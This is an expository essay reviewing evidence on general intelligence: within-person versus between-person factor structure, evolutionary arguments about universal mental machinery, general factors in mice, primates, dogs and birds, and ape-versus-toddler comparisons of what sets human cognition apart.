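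Real data also support this. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports on 101 young adults who did nine tasks on about a hundred days over roughly six months. The tasks measured working memory, memory for lists and pairs, and the speed of comparing items. For each person, the researchers calculated how scores on the tasks correlated across days. This shows, for instance, whether someone who remembered more words than usual on a given day also compared numbers faster than usual that day.

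These patterns differed from person to person, and g was much weaker in them. One measure shows how evenly all nine tasks share in the strongest common dimension. Out of a maximum of 3, it was 2.93 for differences between people but only 2.08 for variation within a person. Much of that variation within a person came from practice, which improves many tasks at once. Without the long-term trends, the figure fell to 1.06. Correlations between people were also nearly useless for predicting a person's good and bad days. For almost all the tasks, they did no better than assuming that the person would perform at their own average.

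However, this doesn't rule out a single cause of g, because the proposed causes, such as nerve efficiency, are supposed to be stable. A property that stays the same for six months can't produce daily ups and downs, however important it is for a person's performance. Daily scores therefore can't reveal what is constant in a person, just as differences between people can't reveal what is constant in a species.

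The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to the position that Borsboom and his co-authors took in 2003. He argued that if g causes test scores, it must act inside individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models that treat g as a cause. The two views are closer than they look, because Borsboom and his co-authors had already accepted that differences between people must come from processes inside people. They denied only that those processes must be the same in everyone, or that each person's mind must contain something that corresponds to g.

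### Is g an adaptation?

This distinction matters for theories about how intelligence evolved. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Kanazawa (2004) proposed that g is a mechanism that evolved to solve new problems, such as stopping a fire started by lightning or crossing a flooded river to rejoin one's group.

Borsboom and Dolan replied that even if humans have such a mechanism, it isn't g. A mechanism exists inside each person, as a heart does, whereas g is a variable on which each person has a position. They quote Jensen, who wrote that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1", meaning by studying one person. By contrast, researchers could in principle discover the mental processes needed to cross a river by studying one person, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered some of the laws of memory.

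Kanazawa later defended his view with an analogy. All humans walk on two legs, yet they differ in how fast they run. In the same way, he thought, general intelligence could be a universal adaptation, and g could measure how people differ in it. Penke and colleagues (2011) rejected this inference in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested*. The analogy itself shows the problem, because running speed depends on muscles, lungs and training, and fast and slow runners are equally two-legged. Measuring the speed of a thousand people would reveal little about how humans came to walk upright. Kanazawa may be right that humans evolved a general ability to solve new problems, but the evidence for g doesn't support that claim.

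### Why complex machinery should be universal

Tooby and Cosmides give an evolutionary reason to think that people share complex mental machinery, which the argument so far doesn't show. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, takes many genes to build, and many of its parts are useless or harmful without the others. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of its parents' genes. If the necessary genes varied from person to person, this mixing would keep breaking up the set.

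Yudkowsky puts a number on this. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population, independently of the others. The share of individuals who have all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

An individual with the complete set would also be unlikely to pass it on. A parent with a single copy of each of the ten genes, all inherited independently, would pass on all ten to only one child in 1,024 on average.

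Real adaptations may need hundreds or thousands of genes, which makes the requirement much stricter. If each of a thousand necessary genes were present in 99 percent of the population, only about one individual in 23,000 would have them all. For 90 percent of individuals to have the full set, each gene would have to be present in about 99.99 percent of the population.

Evolution avoids the problem by adding parts one at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until almost everyone has it. A second gene that works only with the first is then useful to almost everyone who carries it, so it can spread too. By the time a third gene depends on both, the first two are universal. This process builds a complicated machine that every normal member of the species has.

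Men and women have almost all the same genes, even though their reproductive organs are complex and different, so the two sexes are only an apparent counterexample. Everyone carries the instructions for both designs, and in humans a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which the body follows. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs determines the sex. A rarer exception is a large block of genes that stays together from one generation to the next. The ruff, a wading bird, has such a block of about a hundred genes, which produces different types of male. Tooby and Cosmides knew of nothing like it in humans.

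Tooby and Cosmides suspect that people differ genetically as much as they do largely because of parasites. A germ that has adapted to one person's proteins has to adapt again in someone whose proteins are different. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Residents can use all three in the same way, but termites can eat only the wooden one.

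On this view, most inherited psychological differences are side effects. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone starts with the same brain, which then suffers 10,000 microscopic injuries in random places. People would then differ in memory, verbal skill, talents and much else. If psychologists gave them IQ tests and extracted g, they would be studying the effects of the injuries. The brain's design would not appear in the results because it would be the same in everyone.

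### What if thousands of genes each make a small difference?

Geneticists have linked IQ scores to hundreds of places in the genome, each with a tiny effect. This is compatible with the claim that the genes for complex machinery are universal, because a gene can adjust a machine without being a necessary part of it.

Suppose that 1,000 genes each add one point to an ability, and that each is present in half the population, independently of the others. The average person has 500 points. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so more than 99 percent of people have between 450 and 550. Nobody has or needs all 1,000 genes, so sexual reproduction can shuffle them in every generation without breaking anything. Tooby and Cosmides allow for this kind of variation, and expect people to differ in the size or speed of a mechanism, or in how easily something triggers it, as stomachs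 differ in size and acidity.

But small adjustments can add up. If selection raised the frequency of each gene from 50 to 60 percent, the average would rise to 600 points, higher than almost anyone's score in the original population, without any new part. Tooby and Cosmides describe inherited variation as the raw material for future adaptations, and they think evolution usually proceeds in small steps. Some of what separates humans from their ancestors may therefore have begun as ordinary variation among those ancestors. Brain size is an obvious candidate, since it varies both within species and between them.

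The argument from sexual reproduction gives good reason to think that people today share the same complex machinery, but it doesn't show whether this machinery differs from a chimpanzee's in kind or only in amount. To find that out, researchers have to compare the two species.

### What differences among people can still show

Researchers can use differences among people as evidence about what happens inside each person if they combine those differences with a theory. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people, although cancer develops inside individual bodies. They recommend making a psychological theory precise enough to simulate, so that researchers can see what differences among people it would produce and reject it if those don't match the real ones.

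The positive manifold is evidence against the theory that the mind consists of abilities that share no causes and never affect one another, since such abilities would not correlate. But it doesn't help us choose among the four main explanations of g, because they all predict it.

Rare genetic conditions can reveal what the shared machinery needs. Tooby and Cosmides mention phenylketonuria as an example of a severe disruption. People with this condition can't properly break down one of the building blocks of protein, and without treatment they usually develop a serious intellectual disability. Human intelligence must therefore depend on this chemical step. But other mammals need it too, so it doesn't explain why humans can do algebra and chimpanzees can't.

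Yudkowsky's concession that g is some evidence for a shared general capacity is compatible with this. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely g would be if the capacity existed than if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding a positive manifold was 90 percent with a shared general capacity and 60 percent without one. Someone who gave the capacity a 50 percent chance should then raise that to 60 percent after finding a positive manifold. The chance of finding one without the capacity can't be very low, because Thomson's many small processes produce a positive manifold without it, and differences in health might too. A good way to estimate that chance is to test individual mice, pigeons and monkeys, which lack the human ability to learn languages and mathematics, and see whether their scores correlate too.

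## Do other animals have a general factor, and does one appear when species are compared?

Individual mice, monkeys, dogs and birds that do well on one mental test tend to do slightly better on others, so several species seem to have a weak version of g. When researchers compare the averages of many primate species, they find a much stronger general factor. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses g for a factor among individuals of one species and G for a factor among species. Either factor can exist without the other.

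### Mice

The best evidence for g in animals comes from mice. Louis Matzel and his colleagues use a standard set of five tasks, in which mice learn to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find their way through a maze, pick out a smell and find a place in a pool of water. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* reports that the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variance in several experiments. In the largest mouse sample that Burkart and colleagues list, which had 241 animals, it accounted for 38 percent.

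To check whether the general factor arose because fit or calm mice do better at everything, Matzel's group took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Neither physical condition nor fear explained the factor. Mice with high scores explored more, but a drug that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving scores.

The factor also correlates with abilities that resemble those behind human g. The correlation was strongest for selective attention, which the researchers measured by giving mice conflicting sights and smells and rewarding them for following only one. Mice with high scores were also better at working out what a new object meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Training the working memory of mice raised their scores on the general factor, mainly by improving attention. These results fit the explanation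 of g as a shared bottleneck.

Locurto and colleagues, however, found no evidence of g when they gave 60 mice a different set of tasks in 2003. The first factor accounted for only 19 percent of the variance.

### Monkeys, dogs and birds

For *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, an experimenter put cereal behind the same barrier five times, then behind another while the monkey watched. Some monkeys still reached behind the first one. All 11 tasks loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings were only 0.25 to 0.54. Based on the average of the squared loadings, the factor explained 13 percent of the variance in a task, compared with 40 to 50 percent in human test batteries.

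Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 dogs on seven tasks, such as getting food out of a box and discovering which new behaviours earn a treat. They dropped the measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the others, which makes a general factor easier to find. The remaining five measures formed two groups, problem solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. When the researchers retested 72 of the dogs, a model with a common factor above both groups fitted best. But with only two groups, such a factor is just another way of describing the correlation between them. Better evidence comes from a separate test of 59 dogs, where dogs with higher general scores needed fewer attempts to learn which of two stimuli brought a reward.

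Age can produce a general factor by itself if it harms many abilities at once. In one study of 30 rhesus macaques, the first factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance. But the sample included both young adults and very old monkeys, and scores on the factor fell with age. Age mattered little in the dogs, where the first factor accounted for 30 percent of the common variance before the researchers adjusted for age and 28 percent afterwards.

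The pigeon results are harder to interpret. Twenty-two birds, aged 1 to 18, learned which pictures went together, adapted when the rewarded colour changed, remembered a colour for a few seconds and pecked quickly at a lit circle. Some correlations were negative, and the analysis produced two factors. The researchers had doubts about the reaction-time task because it combined the time a bird took to decide with the time it took to move. When they left it out, the remaining four measures all loaded positively on a first factor, which accounted for 44 to 45 percent of the variance. But two of those measures came from the same memory task, and learning the picture pairs barely loaded on the factor.

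Results from wild birds can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. An early study of Western Australian magpies used four non-social tasks and found a factor that accounted for 65 percent of the variance. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, tested 36 magpies from the same population and included a social task in which the bird watched a person hide some cheese. The first factor accounted for 41 percent, and the social task mostly formed a second factor of its own. Because they used only one social task, the researchers couldn't tell whether its social element set it apart.

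In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) gave three tasks to 38 southern pied babblers, group-living birds of the Kalahari. One factor accounted for 59.5 percent of the variance in their scores. Birds with lower scores raised more young per year, so the factor is probably not just a measure of good health. The researchers avoid calling it general intelligence because a single mechanism, such as learning by association, could affect several of the tasks.

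### Do chimpanzees have g?

Two research groups gave chimpanzees much the same tests and reached opposite conclusions about whether the animals have a general factor. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, one for spatial tasks and one that mixed physical and social tasks. They found three factors in the children, and no g in either group. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the battery and found a general factor. Its heritability was about 53 percent, and the results were similar when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

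Burkart and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to statistical choices. Herrmann's group used a confirmatory method, in which researchers decide in advance which tasks belong together and then test that grouping. This is risky with animals, because nobody knows beforehand how a chimpanzee's abilities divide up. Researchers also choose whether to rotate the factors, which means redistributing the variance among them so that each task loads mainly on one. Rotation makes clusters of tasks easier to see, but it can hide a general factor. In the data from Hopkins's group, g seems to appear only when the factors are not rotated.

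The children's results are another reason for caution about Herrmann's conclusion, because an analysis that didn't find g in humans could have missed it in chimpanzees too. Burkart and colleagues consider that study inconclusive, partly because scores on some tasks hardly varied. But the evidence from Hopkins's group is also modest. The loadings run from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to the general factor. As with human g, the factor's heritability doesn't show that it has a single cause. Chimpanzees probably have a general factor, but a weak and uneven one.

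### How strong is g in animals?

Researchers often point out that the first factor accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in animals, much as in humans. This comparison is misleading, because animal batteries are so short. If a battery has *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

share = 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × *r*

With four unrelated tests, the share is already 25 percent. We can also use the formula in reverse to work out *r* from a published share. In practice the correlations are always unequal, so the result is the highest value that their average could have.

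| Sample | Measures | Share of variance | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (the sample of 241) | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| Rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 45% | 0.27 |
| Magpies, with the social task | 4 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Pied babblers | 3 | 59.5% | 0.39 |
| Humans, typical IQ battery | 14 | 50% | 0.46 |

The magpies' 41 percent therefore reflects correlations at most half as strong as those behind a typical human figure of 50 percent.

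*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by collecting the correlations themselves. The average of 555 correlations between cognitive abilities was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Poirier and colleagues called this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. For a correlation of 0.185, the formula gives a share of 35 percent with five tests but only 24 percent with 14. So studies of animals could produce the familiar figures of 30 to 40 percent even though one ability predicts only about 3 percent of the variance in another.

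Poirier and colleagues also argue that methods that reduce many measurements to a few factors can mislead when researchers misapply them. They recommend models that keep every trait separate. In a case study of animals whose family relationships were known, such a model revealed genetic links between abilities that a single factor would have hidden. The correlations behind a factor are worth checking in any case. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, gives the figures for three earlier searches for a general factor, in which 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25.

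Poor measurement may explain some of this weakness. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) points out that researchers rarely know how precise their animal tests are, so a low correlation may mean only that the tests are noisy. If a typical animal task has a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction doubles the average correlation from 0.185 to 0.37. IQ tests are much more reliable, so their correlations need less correction.

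Small samples are another difficulty. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a single correlation of 0.185, a study needs about 230 animals, ten times as many as the tamarin or pigeon studies had. Combining many correlations into one factor helps, but studies as small as these will still often miss a weak g or find a spurious one.

These results bear on Yudkowsky's concession that g is some evidence for the human capacity for general intelligence. Mice have no language or mathematics, yet their scores correlate positively, so the chance of a positive manifold without the human capacity must be fairly high. If it's 80 percent rather than the 60 percent assumed in the earlier example, finding a positive manifold raises a 50 percent belief in the capacity only to 53 percent. Mice may have a modest general ability of their own, but in that case a general factor among individuals still can't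 be what separates humans from mice.

### Ranking the primates

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, looked for G by combining published experiments on 24 genera of non-human primates. The nine types of experiment included detours, tool use, memory after a delay and reversal learning, in which the animal has to notice that the rewarded choice has changed. No genus was especially good at a particular type, but genera differed significantly in overall performance, and the great apes did best. A single overall ranking of the genera correctly predicted 85 percent of the comparisons.

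The general factor among tamarins had predicted only 64.5 percent of comparisons between individuals. Banerjee and colleagues took this as a sign that primate groups differ much more in general ability than individual tamarins do. That would be a rare measurement supporting Yudkowsky's image of the giants. But their inference assumes, as they state, that the two studies contain similar amounts of noise, which is probably false. If each species' score is an average over 25 animals, its random error is only a fifth of one animal's, so rankings of species will be more consistent even if the real differences are no larger.

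Species may also differ in test scores for reasons other than intelligence. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail claimed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and that differences in the senses, motivation and similar factors could explain the results. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species*, a review of his claim, recommends comparing species on specific abilities that researchers can define and measure. Research on marmosets and their relatives shows that his concern is reasonable. Females seemed to solve problems better than males, but they were also more interested in food, while the males kept watch for danger. The difference disappeared once researchers took into account whether the males were attending to the task.

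Deaner and colleagues did not think that such factors could easily explain their results. Reversal learning supports their view, because an animal reaches the crucial part of the test only after learning the first rule, which shows that it can see the objects and wants the food. Reversal learning also had the strongest link to G of all the tasks.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviours, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added an existing collection of reports of deception. Across 62 species, one factor accounted for 65 percent of the variance. It correlated with brain size, performance in learning experiments and the G that Deaner's group had found. This agreement is the best evidence that G is real, because watching animals in the wild and testing them in cages have different weaknesses.

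MacLean and colleagues (2014) measured self-control in many species with two tasks. In one, the animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food. The other was like the tamarins' task with two barriers. Among primates, species with larger brains had more self-control. Burkart and colleagues compared the self-control scores with Deaner's G for the 11 primate species or groups that had both. Even after they allowed for shared ancestry, one measure accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the other. Self-control is one of the executive processes that Kovacs and Conway put at the centre of human g, so G and g may have something in common. But a correlation across 11 averages doesn't show that individuals with more self-control have a higher g.

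### Are species differences greatest on the abilities closest to G?

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, present the strongest challenge to a sharp separation between variation among people and differences between species. They argue that the cognitive differences between primate species are mainly differences in general intelligence. Specialised abilities would then account for less of the gap between a lemur and an ape, and evolution would have worked chiefly by raising or lowering general intelligence. They quote Darwin's view that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is one of degree and not of kind. If they are right, the gap between two species might be a larger version of the difference in intelligence between two people.

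The researchers used the same kinds of reports as Reader's group, for 69 species and five abilities. They took logarithms of the counts and adjusted them for the number of articles published on each species. One factor accounted for 62 percent of the variance. They then compared all 2,346 pairs of species and calculated the average gap on each ability. Abilities with higher loadings on G had larger gaps, and the correlation between the five loadings and the five gaps was 0.985. Correcting for measurement error raised it to 1.05, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

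They also predicted that, if selection acted mainly on G, abilities with higher loadings on G would have evolved faster and would be less similar among closely related species. The correlation between loadings and rates of evolution was 0.81 among all the primates and 0.89 among apes and Old World monkeys. The correlation between loadings and similarity among related species was −0.72 and −0.76 in the same two groups.

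These correlations are less decisive than they look because each has only five data points, one for each ability. The researchers calculated statistical significance as if there were 69, the number of species. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual significance test. The correlation for the gaps still passes easily, but three of the four evolutionary correlations fail and the fourth only just passes.

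The correlation of 0.985 has another weakness, which is that arithmetic guarantees much of it. Whenever the researchers compared two species, they subtracted the score of the species with the lower G from that of the species with the higher G. On average, an ability rises by its loading times its standard deviation for each standard deviation of G. The average gap should therefore be roughly proportional to that product, whatever the ability is. The published figures fit this closely:

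| Ability | Loading on G | Standard deviation | Loading × standard deviation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical deception | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Social learning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Innovation | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Extractive foraging | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Tool use | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

If all five abilities had the same standard deviation, arithmetic alone would make the gaps follow the loadings almost perfectly, even for physical abilities such as sprinting and jumping. But arithmetic doesn't guarantee that species also vary more on the abilities with higher loadings. The correlation between the loadings and this variation was 0.89 before correction, which is barely significant with five data points.

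The way researchers gathered the data could explain even this. Primatologists rarely see deception, so most species have few reports of it or none. An ability with few reports will show little variation between species, and much of that variation will be due to chance, which lowers the ability's loading. Fernandes and colleagues showed that the loadings hardly change when they use only the rank order of the species, so large gaps between species don't by themselves create high loadings. But rare and noisy reports could still reduce both an ability's variation and its loading.

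Some reports also count in more than one category. A chimpanzee that invents a way to fish for termites with a stick shows innovation, tool use and extractive foraging. Reader's group excluded such cases because they might inflate the correlations. Fernandes and colleagues kept them, arguing that a general ability should lead animals to use several abilities together. The choice made little difference to the loadings. A more serious problem, which Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reports count behaviours and not individuals, so a few talented or closely watched animals may represent a whole species.

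Shared ancestry is less of a problem for G itself. Chimpanzees and bonobos resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits from a recent ancestor, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence. But the researchers found nearly the same factor when they removed this effect by comparing evolutionary branches instead of species. The 2,346 pairs of species are still not independent, because each species appears in 68 of them.

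Even if all the results hold, they don't connect G to g. The loadings and the gaps between species both come from species averages, and the study doesn't test how individuals within a species differ. The researchers say their hypothesis still needs testing among individual primates. Their sample also doesn't include humans, so it can't show whether humans differ from apes along the same dimension. The results are good evidence that non-human primate species differ along one broad dimension, but weak evidence that the differences are concentrated there.

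### What happens when the same researchers test several species?

Studies that test several species directly give less support to G. *A Modular Mind* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the results of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks, and found neither G nor g. How the species differed depended on the kind of task. The paper also cites an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed only on certain kinds of task. Herrmann and Call found no general factor in a study of 23 great apes either, though some individuals did consistently well.

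Direct comparisons test every animal in the same way, but Burkart and colleagues point out that they can easily miss G. Seven species is a small sample, and individual scores are noisier than averages. Four of the seven were great apes, whose general abilities are probably similar, so differences in their ways of life may matter more. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, get more of their food by extracting it than gorillas and bonobos do, which may make them readier to handle objects. A broader sample, from lemurs to chimpanzees, would show a larger G for the same reason that a sample of mixed ages shows a larger g.

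### Can there be a G without g?

Some researchers accept that certain species do better than others on nearly everything, but doubt that individuals within a species differ in the same way. These two views are compatible, because correlations between species can differ completely from correlations within them. One possible explanation, which Burkart and colleagues call cumulative modularity, is that species acquire separate, specialised skills one after another, so species with the rarer skills also have the common ones.

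In a hypothetical group of four species, the first has none of three skills, the second has one, the third has that one and another, and the fourth has all three. If we score each skill as 1 when a species has it and 0 when it doesn't, the skills correlate across species at 0.58, 0.58 and 0.33. The first principal component accounts for 67 percent of the variance, about the same as in the data from Reader's group. Yet the skills could be as separate as swimming and singing. Every member of a species could also have exactly the same skills, in which case there would be no g within any species.

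Burkart and colleagues think it is possible but unlikely that specialised skills alone produce a general factor across species (G). Species face different problems, so they should have different combinations of these skills rather than acquire them in the same order. They add that specialised skills need little brain tissue, while G goes with larger brains and more self-control. In their view, studies that find G across species but no general factor within a species (g) have usually tested too few animals. They conclude that the evidence from primates and mice favours general abilities over a mind made only of specialised ones.

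The journal published their article with replies from other researchers, some of whom were not convinced. One group proposed that intelligence is something human observers infer when they see a species with many skills, rather than a trait. On this view, G correlates with brain size because larger brains make room for more skills. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina objected that the article uses "general" in several senses, including flexible development, reasoning and the absence of specialised modules, and that these need not occur together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, for instance, flexible behaviour occurs independently of innovation, problem-solving ability and brain size.

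To settle the dispute, researchers would have to show that g and G depend on the same underlying processes. They have done part of this in mice, where training and tests of attention link g to executive processes. In primates, they have linked G, but not g, to self-control. Burkart and colleagues suggest teaching an animal to solve a problem in one domain and then checking whether it can use the solution in another. If g measures general intelligence, individuals with a high g should be better at this. As of 2017, nobody had tried it in rodents or primates.

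## What separates human cognition from that of chimpanzees?

The studies that found a general factor across primate species left humans out, so they can't show what sets humans apart. Showing that requires giving humans and apes the same tests. The best-known comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007).

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

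The researchers wanted to decide between two ideas. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, with advantages such as better memory and faster learning, they should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special ability to learn from others, there should be an age at which children are ahead on social tasks but no better than apes at problems about objects. The children also had to be too young for school, where they would learn skills that apes have no chance to learn.

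The team tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Herrmann's group later found no g in what appear to be the same children and chimpanzees. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten physical and six social. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
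|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Track a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Track it through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Track it when it changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choose the larger amount after additions | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
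| Find it from the change in shape it causes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Use a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tell a working tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks, average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understand a hint about where a reward is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Notice whether the other person is attending | 59 | 34 | 26 |
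| Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did twice as well on the social ones. The paper concludes that this strongly supports the idea that humans have special social skills, and does not support the idea that they have a uniform advantage in general intelligence.

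However, each average depends heavily on a single task. The researchers first averaged the tasks within six groups. Learning from a demonstration is a group by itself, so its three trials make up a third of the social score and nearly two thirds of the children's lead. Without it, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. The tie on the physical tasks depends on the stick task, which each participant had only one chance to do. Without it, the children average 73 percent and the chimpanzees 67. The children's social lead is therefore real but smaller than it looks, and they may have a small physical lead too.

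Herrmann and colleagues point out that the children were also better at inferring a hidden cause, such as the food that makes a box rattle. The distinctively human ability may therefore be to reason about unseen causes, including other people's thoughts.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers were as good with objects as far more mature apes. The study doesn't show how the two species compare as adults. The apes also had to interact with a human, while the children interacted with their own species. The researchers tried to check whether this affected the results by measuring how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and an ape's boldness did not predict its social scores.

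### Learning from other people

Michael Tomasello, a researcher on the study, thinks that children's early social skills let them learn language, counting and tool use from other people, and that these in turn improve their memory and reasoning. On his view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human brilliance more to sharing information in communities and across generations than to innate brainpower, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), a paper in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, draws the same contrast.

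*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe to eat. People can't taste small amounts of cyanide, which do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who stopped as soon as the root tasted fine might slowly poison the family without noticing. People who follow the traditional recipe are safer, even if none of them knows why it works.

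This account explains how a population can know far more than any of its members could discover, but it doesn't by itself explain why a chimpanzee surrounded by human culture picks up so little of it. There must also be some inherited difference in how the two species learn.

### More capacity of every kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose that human brains can store more information and pass it faster between systems such as memory and attention. They argue that this inherited difference isn't specifically social, and attribute it to a genetic change that gave humans a greater density of neurons in the cortex.

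People learn some tasks much faster than chimpanzees or baboons do, even when the tasks don't require language, tools or dealing with other people. In one test, the subject has to find food under whichever of three objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials on average to reach 90 percent accuracy, and six-year-old children needed 96. People can learn 2,500 pictures in five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference in capacity, because people can name what they see and guess what an experimenter wants. Chimpanzees also do well on some memory tests. After a year of practice, they remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did.

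Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how more of the same ability could produce a new one. A learner who can hold only three letters in mind sees the sequence ABAB as ABA or BAB, and never sees that AB repeats. Holding one more letter makes the pattern visible, so a small increase in memory lets the learner discover a whole class of rules. Many rules, including analogies such as "a dog is to a wolf as a cat is to a cougar", need at least four items.

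A bonobo learned to use a keyboard of symbols alongside a human child. Over nine months, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could use word order to tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests that named two objects at once, such as the peas and the sweet potatoes. This suggests a limit on how much he could hold in mind, though it may not be his only limit.

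### A different kind of reasoning

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject Darwin's view that the mental difference between humans and other animals is only one of degree. They accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as which of two objects is larger. But they think only humans can compare the relations themselves, whatever the objects look like. A young child understands that a bird relates to its nest as a dog relates to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

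Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, the animal sees a pair of identical pictures, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. Penn and colleagues argue that animals can pass by judging how varied each display is. They cite an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, in which two baboons and two people learned a version with 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same", but did no better than chance on "different".

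Information theory shows why variety could explain this. With *n* equally common kinds of icon, a display has log₂ *n* bits of variety:

- 16 different icons: log₂ 16 = 4 bits
- 2 different icons: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- any number of identical icons: log₂ 1 = 0 bits

With fewer icons, the variety in a "different" display falls much closer to zero, while the variety in a "same" display stays at zero. An animal that judges variety should therefore start to fail on exactly the trials the baboons failed. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two baboons, but similar results from pigeons support it.

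Penn and colleagues also argue that language alone can't explain the human advantage. They describe a man who could no longer use or understand sentences after brain damage, but still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning. Deaf children with no language to copy have invented sign languages with complex structure. Because animals fail in similar ways on tasks about space, tools, causes and other minds, Penn and colleagues think it more likely that animals lack one ability shared by all these tasks than many separate ones.

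### Which evidence would decide?

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the gap between human and ape cognition to information capacity, while Penn and colleagues attribute it to the ability to represent relations. Researchers could compare these explanations by giving apes pairs of tasks that require them to remember the same number of items for the same length of time, with only one task in each pair requiring them to compare relations. If apes failed only the relational tasks, capacity alone would not explain the gap. Keeping every item in view should also help apes if their problem is memory, but not if they can't represent the relation at all.

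Human adults already provide some evidence. When they have to keep other things in mind, they base their analogies more on the objects themselves and less on the relations between them. Cantlon and Piantadosi count this in favour of their theory, but Penn and colleagues should also expect it if relational reasoning is a separate ability that needs memory.

Researchers also dispute why children lead chimpanzees in learning from demonstrations. Tomasello attributes this lead to a specialised social skill. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from a demonstration takes more capacity than learning alone, because the demonstrator sets the pace. An experiment could let chimpanzees watch a demonstration as often as they liked. If they caught up with children, the obstacle would have been pace and memory, but if they still learned much more alone than from a demonstration, it would be specifically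 social.

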